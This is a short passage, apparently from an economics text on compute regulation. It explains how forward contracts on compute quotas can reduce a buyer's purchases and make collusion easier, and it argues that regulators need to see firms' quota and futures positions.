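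If the buyer instead holds a contract that pays when the price falls, it has more reason to limit its purchases. With such a contract on two quotas, it buys only 2.67 and the loss rises to 5.44. Montero, citing his work with Liski, adds that forward trading can also make it easier for a few large firms to collude when they interact repeatedly. A compute regulator would therefore need to see each large firm's quotas and futures positions, including those on foreign exchanges.
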